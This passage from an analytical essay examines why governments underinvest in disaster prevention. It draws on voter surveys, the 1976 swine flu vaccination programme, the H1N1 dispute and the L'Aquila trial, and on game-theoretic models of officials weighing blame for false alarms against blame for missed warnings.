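Researchers on both sides agree that governments spend too little on preventing disasters. They disagree about whether voters fail to value prevention, voters fail to see it, or officials fail to realise that voters want it.

The surveys are strong evidence that voters are not simply indifferent to prevention. They don't show how much weight voters give it, since someone can prefer prevention to relief and still never change their vote over either.

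Voters may be more likely to reward prevention when it is visible. Under Project Impact, a federal programme run by a Democratic administration in the late 1990s, FEMA gave each of 57 communities 500,000 or 1 million dollars for preparedness and involved local businesses and community leaders. The change in the Democratic presidential vote from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 per cent higher in counties with the programme than in other counties. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because they could not control for other differences that might explain it.

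Officials may also misjudge their constituents. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public, and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. But legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters' preferences on preparedness. According to Gilens and colleagues, who discuss the same research, legislators wrongly believed that constituents cared more about relief. When members of the public learned what their state was spending, they wanted it to spend about six times as much on both preparedness and relief.

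In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Nicholas Short, one of the researchers behind the governor experiment, tells officials they are wrong to assume that voters will not reward spending on prevention, or may punish it. But legislators could misjudge what constituents want and still predict correctly how they vote. Whatever the polls show, Healy and Malhotra's results would give any incumbent a reason to favour relief.

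Short considers a backlash unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, the project has support from both parties, and officials explain the suffering and loss it is meant to avoid. But when a warning is uncertain, opponents will argue that the spending is wasteful.

The explanation that voters don't notice prevention fits the evidence best of the three, because it can account for both the support in surveys and the lack of reward in elections. It is still unclear why voters ignored even the largest projects, but a project that is large in a federal budget may still get little news coverage.

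### Threats without a precedent

Suppose no dam of the minister's type has ever failed. If voters do not value prevention, explaining the danger will win the minister little credit. They might change their minds only after a dam collapses somewhere else, and even then the effect could fade. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

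If voters value prevention but do not notice it, publicity should help. The minister can show them the cracked rock, the engineers' report and the construction work, but cannot point to a city that a similar dam has destroyed. Bechtel and Mannino, by contrast, could cite the cost of Katrina. Anderson and colleagues found that information about past losses can raise support for preparedness without requiring difficult predictions about future ones. When a threat has caused no past losses, the minister has only predictions, and the farmers who depend on the reservoir can hire their own engineers to dispute them.

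People who had lived through disasters were no keener on preparation than anyone else, so the public's lack of direct experience may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. A believable estimate of the losses might persuade voters more than the memory of a past disaster.

If officials are misreading voters, a favourable poll could give the minister the confidence to act. But existing surveys asked about dangers that everyone recognises, such as floods, storms and epidemics, and support for preventing those may not extend to a danger that many people doubt is real. A useful poll would have to ask whether voters support work on this dam at this price, and tell them that the dam has a 95 per cent chance of standing if nothing is done.

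## Blame for false alarms and for missed warnings

Officials who earn little credit for preventing a disaster may still act if they expect worse blame for doing nothing. The argument that officials wait for certainty to avoid blame assumes instead that observers punish false alarms more reliably than misses that officials can excuse. Several well-documented cases show what happened to officials who made each kind of error, and in one of them the officials also recalled which kind of blame they had feared.

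### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training centre in New Jersey, began to fall ill with flu. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an official study for the US health secretary, reconstructs what followed. Most of the recruits had a common strain, but on 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks epidemics, identified swine flu in four samples, one of them from a soldier who had died.

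Scientists believed that a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. People under 50 probably had no antibodies against it, and it had evidently passed from person to person. But no laboratory test could tell whether the virus was as deadly as the 1918 one, and it did not seem to be spreading. By early March, investigators knew of one death, thirteen sick men and up to 500 recruits who had caught the virus and resisted it, all at Fort Dix. They found no other human outbreak anywhere.

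The CDC's outside vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but they kept these figures to themselves because they considered them personal judgements, not science. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government should stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and a reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered. The staff of David Sencer, the CDC's director, had already dismissed stockpiling. The vaccine took two weeks to give protection, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in less time.

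Sencer then wrote a memorandum that went up to President Gerald Ford. It described widespread swine flu as a "strong possibility" and recommended vaccinating the whole population in three months, for 134 million dollars. It also called for a decision within two weeks, before manufacturers lost their supply of the fertilised eggs in which they grew the vaccine. The health secretary, David Mathews, went further and told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. Five days earlier, most of the advisers had put the risk of widespread swine flu at 20 per cent or less.

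Ford wanted to hear from the experts himself, so on 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands on whether to proceed, and everyone raised a hand. He then offered to hear doubts in private, but nobody came forward, and he announced the programme that afternoon. One of the experts later regretted not having advised him to wait until the threat was certain.

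Vaccination began on 1 October, after Congress had agreed that injured people would sue the government instead of the manufacturers. The pandemic never came, but in November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, and reports of other cases soon followed. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Early data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times as likely, though the risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would lead to about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

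### Who paid for the false alarm

Joseph Califano, who became health secretary when Jimmy Carter succeeded Ford in January 1977, decided within weeks to replace Sencer. The news broke on 7 February, during a public meeting where Sencer was presenting the CDC's advice, and onlookers assumed that Califano was making him a scapegoat for the swine flu programme. But according to Neustadt and Fineberg, Califano's team thought that Sencer had run the agency for too long, that a new administration was a good time for a change, and that swine flu had made him less effective. Califano later chose Sencer's assistant director as the new head of the CDC.

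Ford, who had approved the programme, lost the election of November 1976, but the programme had hardly featured in the campaign and the false alarm probably lost him few votes. The official who had recommended the programme lost his post partly because of the false alarm.

The programme's critics objected to much more than a wasted precaution. Neustadt and Fineberg trace its bad reputation to side effects, trouble over children's doses and legal liability, dissent among experts, poor public relations and doubts about Ford's motives. The side effects mattered most at the end, because the government appeared to have injured people it had urged to get vaccinated. Sencer, the former director, and his colleague Millar argue in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that the benefits of vaccination would have far outweighed this small risk if swine flu had spread.

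The false alarm does not prove that the decision was wrong. Ford asked Congress for 135 million dollars. If the chance of a pandemic was 2 per cent, that was worth spending to prevent at least 6.75 billion dollars of losses. If the chance was 20 per cent, preventing 675 million was enough. A severe pandemic could have done that much damage. Neustadt and Fineberg make a fairer criticism, which would apply even if the pandemic had come. They argue that officials committed to vaccinating everyone when they only needed to order the vaccine, and never settled what evidence would make them reconsider.

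### What the officials feared

Officials had expected blame whatever they did. One CDC staff member recalled thinking that people would accuse the agency of crying wolf if no pandemic came, and that a pandemic like the one in 1918 "would wreck us". Several of Ford's advisers remembered telling him that he could not win politically.

Most of them still thought a missed warning would be harder to defend than a false alarm. John Seal, an official at the National Institutes of Health, recalled that he or a colleague warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Mathews believed no administration could face voters after a pandemic and explain that it had not tried because the chance was only 2 or 5 per cent. Sencer advised in his memorandum that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths.

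The memorandum also made it harder to do nothing. One of Ford's aides called it "a gun to our head", because it would leak if the president rejected it.

These officials could therefore expect more blame for a missed warning than for a false alarm, which favoured action. Fear of blame was not their only motive, and Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that Ford simply wanted to protect public health. But an official who thought only about blame would have had good reason to make the same choice. Sencer lost his post, but thirty years later he and Millar still held that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

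### The dispute over H1N1

In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 virus, or swine flu, after 74 countries had confirmed cases. Some European governments had vaccine contracts that took effect as soon as the WHO declared a pandemic. The illness proved mild for most people, although countries had reported more than 17,900 deaths by late April 2010.

Paul Flynn, a British member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, investigated the response to H1N1 for the Assembly. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), he criticised the WHO and European governments for wasting large sums of public money and frightening people needlessly. He objected that the WHO had dropped "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its published definition of a pandemic shortly before declaring one. He also objected that it would not name its expert advisers,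 so outsiders could not check whether they had ties to drug companies. The Assembly voted 60 to 1, with one abstention, for a resolution calling for more openness, according to IP-Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010).

The WHO's special adviser on pandemic influenza, Keiji Fukuda, told Flynn that he would rather see a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine than a severe one with too little. The WHO appointed a committee of outside experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, to review its conduct. Fineberg had helped write the study of the 1976 programme. IP-Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic* (2011) notes that the committee's preliminary report cleared the WHO of malfeasance but found several shortcomings.

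Fineberg wrote in the final report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (WHO, 2011), that the world had been lucky and was poorly prepared for a severe pandemic. The committee did not assess whether the response had been worth its cost, so it did not answer Flynn's charge of waste.

The false alarm, if it was one, did little visible harm to careers. The WHO published the names of its fifteen advisers in August 2010, and PACE (2010) quoted Flynn as saying they had got it wrong. Margaret Chan, the director-general who had declared the pandemic, won a second term in 2012. Flynn worried that fear of blame would lead to too much action. He warned that policymakers facing an uncertain health threat might choose whatever protected them from accusations, which he called the "umbrella phenomenon".

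### Ignoring the next warning

False alarms can also do harm without anyone being blamed, if people stop responding to warnings. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

Both reactions occurred in Carnation, a small town in Washington state that lies below a dam owned by the city of Seattle. According to the magazine Nautilus, the dam's warning system sounded eight false alarms in four years, the first in July 2020. Carnation's mayor, Jim Ribail, publicly blamed Seattle. Residents also stopped evacuating. Each time the siren sounded, Ribail drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. People in the town could easily have blamed Seattle and still evacuated, or stopped evacuating without blaming the city.

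Evidence for the cry-wolf effect is mixed. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. A survey of more than 4,000 people in the south-east found that residents of areas with many false alarms were still among the most likely to take shelter. Other research has linked high local rates of false alarms to more deaths and injuries.

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, had people in the United Kingdom play a ten-season game. Each season, players received 500 points and a forecast of extreme weather, and chose how much they would pay for protection. One group's forecasts were designed to produce false alarms in about 47 per cent of the first nine seasons, compared with 14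 per cent for a group with accurate forecasts. The first group paid less for protection after a warning.

A third group received forecasts that missed extreme weather just as often. This group paid more for protection than the group with accurate forecasts, with or without a warning. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the probability given in the forecast, so stating the probability may guide people's decisions more than a perfect record would.

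An official may hold back a weak warning for a good reason, so that people heed the next one. To an outsider, this would look much like blame avoidance. But this concern applies mainly to warnings that the public must act on, and it would not give a minister much reason to leave a dam unrepaired.

### How voters judge incumbents after disasters

Voters punish incumbents after disasters for more than missed warnings. In *Make It Rain?*, Gasper and Reeves (2011) compared damage from severe weather with county results in elections for president and governor between 1970 and 2006. Presidents and governors both lost some support when the damage was worse, even though neither controls the weather. Voters responded much more strongly to what the officials did afterwards. When a governor asked for federal disaster aid and the president refused, the president lost votes and the governor gained them.

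A refusal of this kind is hard to excuse because the need is plain, one person decides, and the governor can tell every voter who said no. A minister who postpones work on a dam before any disaster is much less exposed to blame. The study therefore shows that voters can punish inaction, but not whether they punish officials who ignored an uncertain warning.

Voters find it harder to assign blame when several officials share responsibility. After Hurricane Katrina, Malhotra and Kuo (2008), in *Attributing Blame*, asked Americans to rank seven officials by their blame for the deaths and damage. Respondents saw the officials' parties, their jobs, or both. Knowing the parties led people to blame officials from the opposing party, while knowing the jobs led them to judge more by who had been responsible for what.

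Officials' careers varied just as much after Hurricane Katrina. Michael Brown, the head of the federal emergency agency, resigned two weeks after the storm, while Ray Nagin, the mayor of New Orleans, won re-election the following year. Much of the criticism of Brown was about the slow rescue, not the neglect of the levees before the storm.

Emergency managers in Hawaii have resigned after both kinds of error. In January 2018 a state agency mistakenly warned residents of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction. The head of the agency, Vern Miyagi, resigned that month. In August 2023, officials on Maui did not sound the sirens as wildfires approached, partly for fear that people would flee into the hills, towards the fire. About 100 people died, and the county's emergency chief, Herman Andaya, resigned within ten days, citing his health. The missile alert was a blunder,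 not a reasonable response to an uncertain threat, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to a false alarm that was justified when it was issued.

### The L'Aquila trial

An earthquake in Italy led to harsh punishment for a missed danger. By early 2009, months of small tremors had unsettled the city of L'Aquila, and a local technician was alarming people with unofficial predictions of a large earthquake. On 31 March, the national civil protection department brought leading scientists to the city to assess the risk. Before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, a claim that seismologists reject. He agreed with the reporter's suggestion that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

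Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. They argued that the seven had assessed the risk carelessly and given residents false reassurance. They accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, although news reports around the world described scientists on trial for failing to predict it. Relatives of the dead testified that their families used to leave the house after a strong tremor, but had stayed indoors this time because of what the experts had told them.

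In October 2012 the court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

The courts upheld only the conviction of the man who had publicly told people not to worry. If he had said that nobody could rule out a large earthquake, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case, even if he had done nothing to protect the city. A cautious official would learn from this to avoid reassuring people, but not necessarily to take precautions.

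The L'Aquila case also shows how severe the punishment for a miss can be. Seven people faced prison, whereas Sencer lost his post after a false alarm. But L'Aquila was a single prosecution that mostly failed on appeal, so it is little evidence of how often officials who miss a danger are punished.

### How people judge acts, omissions and outcomes

Omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, helps to explain why observers sometimes forgive inaction. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) tested this in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* with a story about a tennis player who knows that a certain food will make his opponent ill. In one version he recommends it, and in another he says nothing when his opponent orders it. Many participants judged the recommendation worse, although the player wanted the same result in both versions.

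The bias also affects decisions about precautions. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) described a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent the disease but kill some children. Many people would refuse the vaccine unless it killed far fewer than 10. They treated deaths from vaccination as worse than deaths from the disease, much as critics in 1976 blamed the government for the victims of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

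Omission bias gives officials a reason to wait when the precaution itself can hurt people. It matters less for a dam, because reinforcing one takes money and water but doesn't make anyone sick. The bias is also weaker when someone has a duty to act. We blame a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown more than we blame a tourist who does the same, and a minister responsible for dams has a duty more like the lifeguard's.

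Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the decision-maker could not have known the outcome. In five experiments reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students and varied only the result. The students rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when the result was good, even though those who were asked said that results should not affect such ratings.

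This bias hurts officials after either kind of error, because it makes a justified precaution look foolish when the threat turns out not to be real and an unclear warning look obvious after a disaster. It also protects a reckless official who waits and is lucky, because nobody has a reason to ask about the gauge readings if the dam holds.

Which of the two errors people care more about can also change once both have happened. Rude and Shaddy (2024), in *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, told participants about a policy that would let ten guilty people escape punishment and punish ten innocent ones. Participants could correct only one of these mistakes. Sixty per cent chose to stop the guilty from escaping when the mistakes were still to come, but only 29 per cent chose to correct that mistake when both had already happened. In a larger experiment, with examples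 such as fines for wasting water, the share fell from 53 to 13 per cent.

Voters might change their minds in the same way about a precaution that burdens particular people. They could demand that the government take no chances with a dam, then sympathise with the farmers who lost their water unnecessarily. But the experiments were about punishment rather than warnings, and participants chose which mistake to correct, not whom to blame. Rude and Shaddy's explanation is that people who suffer undeservedly are easier to imagine, especially once they exist. Those people are the farmers after a false alarm, but after a missed warning they are the residents of a flooded city, who by the same reasoning should attract far more sympathy.

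### What makes inaction excusable

The simplest excuse for waiting is that the evidence was unclear, but it may not work after a catastrophe. Although the evidence from Fort Dix was very thin, Mathews doubted that voters would accept that as a reason for doing nothing. The excuse should work better when the harm is moderate or slow to appear, because observers then have less reason to review what officials knew.

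Disagreement among experts is a stronger excuse, since a politician can claim to have followed one side. Ford did not have that excuse, because Alexander was not at the meeting on 24 March and none of the experts there spoke against the programme. "If you've got unanimity, you'd better go with it," Ford said later. If even two or three had argued for stockpiling, he could have delayed the injections and cited those experts afterwards.

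Shared responsibility protects officials by leaving observers unsure whom to punish. Malhotra and Kuo's results suggest that this protection is strongest when the public knows little about each official's role, but that people then assign blame according to party loyalty. An official whose opponents are in the majority may therefore get no protection.

Finally, an official is safer from blame if nobody can produce a specific warning the official received. Sencer's memorandum took this defence away from Ford. Critics who later vilified the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin for rearming too slowly in the 1930s could also quote public warnings he had received. In formal models, such an excuse also makes waiting more attractive, because it lowers the expected punishment for a miss.

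Officials who raise a false alarm can use some of the same excuses. Ford could point to a room of scientists who had all raised their hands, and Sencer to the CDC's outside advisers, who had confirmed their support by telephone the day after their meeting. But Sencer had written the recommendation to vaccinate everyone, and he lost his post despite the advisers' support. An adviser may have more to fear from a false alarm than the politician who takes the advice, which could make advisers reluctant to put a strong warning in writing.

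### When the asymmetry favours waiting

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often officials are blamed for false alarms or missed warnings, and they can't show what share of either ends a career. People remember the swine flu programme because it went badly, and L'Aquila because of the trial. Few people write books about unnecessary precautions that annoyed nobody, or about warnings that officials ignored without consequence.

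A better test would track every warning of one kind, whatever happened next. Tornado warnings come closest to allowing this. Most are false alarms, yet forecasters keep issuing them and are not expected to resign when a storm passes harmlessly, so blame for false alarms is evidently not inevitable. Each warning causes little disruption, forecasters follow a settled routine, and everyone knows that tornadoes are real. Officials who must make one expensive decision about a new threat have none of these advantages.

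The evidence therefore does not support the premise in general. It is most plausible when a precaution is costly or harmful to people who can complain, one official has clearly approved it, and the harm from waiting would be gradual or hard to trace to anyone. It is least plausible when waiting could lead to sudden deaths and a written warning identifies both the danger and the person who could have prevented it. The officials of 1976 believed they faced the second situation, and they acted on odds that most of their advisers put at 20 per cent or less.

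The minister whose dam gauges are drifting could be in either situation. A signed report giving a 5 per cent chance of collapse would make waiting dangerous for the minister as well as the city. If the engineers say only that the readings need further study, and a regional authority shares responsibility for the dam, waiting is much safer for the minister, though the dam is just as likely to fail.

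## Models of an official deciding whether to act

The cases of swine flu and L'Aquila show what particular officials feared or suffered, but not how lopsided blame has to be before an official waits too long. Economists and political scientists have studied that question with game-theoretic models, in which officials choose whether to act, voters choose whether to re-elect them, and each side anticipates the other. A model's conclusions hold only where its assumptions do, so comparing several models helps show which of the four premises are necessary to the argument.

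### Voters who judge by results

Fishman and Klunover model an incumbent who can take a costly precaution against a possible disaster. The incumbent may be competent or incompetent, and voters cannot tell which. An incompetent incumbent knows only the average probability of disaster, p. A competent one also has private information, such as a confidential engineering report, and so knows the probability in this particular case, p'. Both kinds care only about re-election.

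Suppose first that voters judge purely by results. If the incumbent waits, everyone finds out whether the threat was real, and voters re-elect the incumbent unless a disaster occurs. If the incumbent acts, voters learn with probability 1 − y whether the precaution was necessary. If they do learn, they re-elect the incumbent if it was necessary and vote the incumbent out if it wasn't.

With probability y, voters never find out. In that case, they give the incumbent the benefit of the doubt, because they know that competent incumbents act only when the danger is greater than usual.

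The incumbent therefore compares two ways of losing office. Waiting loses the election if the threat is real, which has probability p'. Acting loses it only if the threat is not real and voters find that out, which has probability (1 − p') × (1 − y). Acting is safer when p' is greater than (1 − p') × (1 − y), or equivalently when

p' > (1 − y) / (2 − y).

This is the incumbent's evidence threshold. An incompetent incumbent applies it to the average probability and so makes the same choice in every case.

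To compare the threshold with the public interest, suppose the minister's dam stands above a small town, so a collapse would cost 10 billion dollars instead of 50 billion. Reinforcement still costs 1 billion, so the benchmark is 10 per cent. Suppose too that one in ten dams with drifting gauges fails, so p is 10 per cent. The benchmark and the average probability are also equal in Fishman and Klunover's basic case.

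| Chance that voters never learn whether action was needed (y) | Minister's threshold | Error compared with the 10 per cent benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | Waits when p' is between 10 and 50 per cent |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | Waits when p' is between 10 and 33 per cent |
| 1 (as a limit) | 0 | Acts when p' is below 10 per cent |

Suppose voters always find out when a minister has made the wrong decision, and vote the minister out for either error. The minister can err by repairing a dam that would have held or by leaving one that collapses. A minister who knows that the dam has a 40 per cent chance of collapsing then leaves it alone, because it is more likely to hold. Waiting costs the public 4 billion dollars on average, four times the price of the repair, but the minister's chance of losing office doesn't depend on how much worse a collapse would be for the town.

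Officials who expect equal blame for a false alarm and a miss can still wait too long if a miss does far more harm. The argument that blame avoidance causes delay therefore doesn't need to assume that observers punish false alarms more reliably than misses.

As y rises, voters can learn less about whether a precaution was needed, and the minister acts more readily. When y is 8/9, the minister's threshold equals the benchmark, and above that the minister acts on weaker warnings than the public interest justifies. This is because voters would notice if the dam collapsed, but they cannot identify a false alarm if they cannot check whether it would have failed. An unseen benefit of prevention does not by itself make officials wait, and in this model it pushes them towards overreaction.

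That result depends on voters giving the minister the benefit of the doubt. Fishman and Klunover also consider voters who are harder to persuade that a precaution was worthwhile. If voters reject any minister who takes a precaution unless they can confirm that it was needed, the threshold becomes 1/(2 − y). The threshold is 2/3 when y is 0.5 and approaches 1 as y approaches 1, so a benefit that voters cannot see does lead the minister to wait.

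Voters who reason as the model assumes would behave like this only if they had very high standards. They would know that a competent minister with a threshold of 2/3 acts only when the probability is higher than that, and would still have to consider the action unjustified. Voters who see only the bill and a dam that is still standing could more easily reach the same conclusion.

In this model, losing an election is the only penalty the minister faces. A minister who also feared prosecution or lasting disgrace after a collapse, or who cared what happened to the town, would act on weaker evidence than these thresholds suggest.

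### When voters forgive a miss

Fishman and Klunover assume that an incumbent always loses the election after a miss. Voters do sometimes hold poor preparation against an incumbent. Gilens and colleagues describe research by Arceneaux and Stein in a large American city that had flooded severely shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents they surveyed thought government policy had affected how ready their area was for a flood, and residents' opinions on this were linked to whether they opposed the mayor.

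A disaster does not have to end an official's career. *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues that disasters should affect elections even if voters are rational and don't blame incumbents for events beyond their control, because a disaster changes what voters can learn about the incumbent. By that reasoning, a minister who had neglected a dam but organised an excellent evacuation might stay in office.

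A small extension, which is not part of Fishman and Klunover's model, shows how much forgiveness matters. Suppose that voters forgive a miss with probability e, perhaps because the evidence was unclear or several officials shared the responsibility. Waiting now costs the minister the election with probability p' × (1 − e), and the threshold becomes

(1 − y) / (2 − y − e).

The table gives the threshold for several values of y and e, rounded to the nearest per cent.

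| | No miss forgiven (e = 0) | Half forgiven (e = 0.5) | Nine in ten forgiven (e = 0.9) | All forgiven (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 0** | 50% | 67% | 91% | 100% |
| **y = 0.5** | 33% | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| **y = 0.9** | 9% | 17% | 50% | 100% |

With y at 0.5, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when voters forgive half of all misses, and to 5/6 when they forgive nine in ten. If they forgive every miss, the minister waits for certainty, because only acting could lose the minister the election.

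The threshold depends only on how likely voters are to punish each error. They punish a false alarm with probability 1 − y and a miss with probability 1 − e. If the two probabilities are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. For the minister to act at the 10 per cent benchmark, voters must be nine times as likely to punish a miss as a false alarm. For the dam above the large city, where the benchmark is 2 per cent, they must be forty-nine times as likely. The more a disaster would cost compared with the precaution, the more blame must be weighted towards misses for officials to make the right decision.

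Excuses can therefore do great damage where the stakes are very unequal. If y is 0.9 and voters forgive no misses, the minister acts when the chance of a collapse reaches 9 per cent, almost exactly as the public interest requires. If voters forgive nine misses in ten, the minister waits until a collapse is more likely than not.

The extension is too simple in treating e as fixed, because voters probably forgive less after a deadlier disaster or a stronger warning. A minister who knows that the chance of collapse is 80 per cent can hardly expect as much forgiveness as one who was told 15 per cent. The highest thresholds in the table are therefore less realistic for officials whose information is likely to become public. But a minister can raise e by sharing responsibility or keeping warnings off paper, and then has less reason to act on the warnings.

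### Precautions that nobody notices

Voters in Fishman and Klunover's model always see whether the incumbent acted, even if they never learn whether it was necessary. Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, assume instead that voters cannot see the action, only the outcome. Voters use the outcome to judge the policymaker's ability before deciding whether to keep them in office.

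Fox and Van Weelden find that a policymaker who wants to stay in office neglects to prevent a crisis that is rare enough, even one so catastrophic that the public would want precautions taken. The policymaker works instead on things that benefit the public when no crisis occurs.

In a simplified example, a minister has time either to improve dam safety or to lower electricity bills. If the dam would have held anyway, lower bills raise the minister's chance of re-election by 5 percentage points, and nobody notices safety work. If the dam would have failed, safety work prevents the collapse and raises the minister's chance by 80 points.

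When the probability of failure is 1 per cent, work on safety adds an average of 0.8 points and lower bills add almost 5. The minister will prefer to cut bills unless it exceeds about 6 per cent. The cost of a collapse does not affect this calculation, because the minister can lose office only once, whether the damage is 50 million dollars or 50 billion.

The two models give officials opposite incentives because they differ in what voters cannot see. In the first, voters see the precaution but cannot tell whether it was needed, which makes acting safer for the official. When voters do not see the precaution at all, an official who takes it gives up the chance to impress them with something else. The small sums in Healy and Malhotra's study, about a dollar per person over three years, are closer to this second case. A billion-dollar repair that empties a reservoir is closer to the first, and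 an official who hesitates over it is more likely to be worried about blame than about a lack of credit.

### Voters who look for competence

Voters are choosing someone to make the next decision, so they may care more about what the last one reveals of the incumbent's judgement than about how it turned out. Fishman and Klunover find that this can make decisions worse, even though it sounds more sensible than judging by results. A competent incumbent who faces such voters ignores private information and either always acts or never acts.

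Incompetent ministers cannot tell which dams are dangerous, but they imitate whatever looks competent. Suppose voters expected them to leave every dam alone, and expected competent ministers to reinforce only the dangerous ones. Reinforcing a dam would then prove competence, so incompetent ministers would start doing it. But if they reinforced every dam, leaving one alone would become the proof of competence, and they would switch back. Behavior is stable only if both kinds of minister always make the same choice, so that voters learn nothing from it.

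Whether ministers always act or never act depends on what voters would think of a minister who broke the pattern. Ministers never act if voters would take a costly precaution as a sign of incompetence, and always act if voters would take inaction as one. Gerald Ford's health secretary believed that no administration could defend doing nothing about swine flu, even if the chance of a pandemic was only 2 per cent, which is close to the case where ministers always act.

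In cases where ministers never act, better evidence makes no difference. Even a minister who is certain that the dam will collapse gains nothing by reinforcing it, because voters would remove the minister as surely for the precaution as for the disaster. An outsider might mistake this inaction for waiting for certainty.

A numerical example shows what the public loses. Suppose a confidential report reveals that one dam in five has a 50 per cent chance of collapse and the other four are safe, so the average risk is still 10 per cent. If voters judge by results and y is 0.5, a competent minister's threshold is 1/3, so the minister reinforces only the dangerous dam. That costs 1 billion dollars for every five dams, or 200 million per dam. Reinforcing every dam would cost 1 billion per dam. Reinforcing none would cost the same on average, because one dam in ten would collapse, with a loss of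 10 billion.

Outcome bias can therefore have benefits. Voters who judge by results sometimes remove a minister for a reasonable decision, but they also give competent ministers a reason to use what they know. Fishman and Klunover suggest that voters' backward-looking behaviour after natural disasters, which researchers have observed, may be beneficial for this reason.

Their result depends heavily on the information being private. If the minister could publish the engineers' report and voters trusted it, voters could judge the decision by the evidence instead of by what the decision alone suggested about the minister. An incompetent minister could not easily fake a convincing report, but might hire engineers who would write whatever the minister wanted.

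### Voters who suspect the minister's motives

Voters may also doubt whether an official who spends on prevention is acting in their interest. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) study prevention that has an immediate cost and brings benefits over time. Voters in their model do not know politicians' motives.

Gailmard and Patty show that fully rational voters may re-elect incumbents at very high rates even though they are certain those incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters. The same voters would punish an incumbent who spent more. According to Gilens and colleagues, the underlying worry is that governments will spend prevention money corruptly or inefficiently.

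A simple example, separate from Gailmard and Patty's own mathematics, shows how this could happen. Of 100 ministers, each responsible for one dam, 80 are honest and 20 secretly profit from construction contracts. One dam in ten is dangerous. Honest ministers reinforce only dangerous dams, so 8 of them act, while all 20 corrupt ministers reinforce theirs. Voters cannot tell which dams are dangerous and just see 28 ministers spending a billion dollars each. Only 8 of those 28 are honest, so a minister who spends has a 29 per cent chance of being honest, compared with 80 per cent for a replacement picked at random. Voters who want honest ministers should choose the replacement.

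An honest minister who foresees this may leave even a dangerous dam alone, and corrupt ministers who value their careers may hold back too. Voters then know that some dangerous dams will go unrepaired, but they have no reason to remove the minister, since a replacement would face the same incentives. Voters can want more prevention in general and still distrust a minister who offers it.

The argument assumes that voters cannot check whether the work is necessary and that enough politicians would gain from unnecessary work. It holds even if voters are far-sighted and value prevention properly. It also holds if no one later discovers that the threat was not real, because the spending itself arouses suspicion. A stronger warning would help an honest minister only if it also convinced voters that the minister had not exaggerated the threat.

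UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes an experiment by Andrews and colleagues that offers some support for this mechanism. The researchers let leaders exaggerate what they told citizens about prevention, and varied whether the leaders profited if citizens contributed too much. When leaders stood to profit, citizens trusted them less and contributed less.

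The governor experiment by Gilens and colleagues suggests that voters would not punish higher spending on prevention, because respondents preferred a governor who had spent more. But they had little reason to suspect an imaginary governor of helping a contractor. Real elections are also a poor test. If incumbents expect voters to punish higher spending, few will spend enough for anyone to observe the punishment.

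### Voters who would rather not believe the warning

Politicians may also ignore a danger because voters find it too unpleasant to think about. Denter (2024), in *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction*, models an election between two candidates who know for certain whether climate change is mild or severe. Both want only to win, and each commits to a policy suited to either mild or severe climate change. Voters have their own imperfect information, but if they interpreted it without bias, a majority would choose the right policy whenever the candidates offered different ones.

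The voters in this model feel anxious when they expect a bad future, and can ease this by giving frightening information less weight than it deserves. If they do, a candidate who proposes strong measures loses to one who does not. Both candidates then offer the policy suited to mild climate change, even when they know that climate change is severe.

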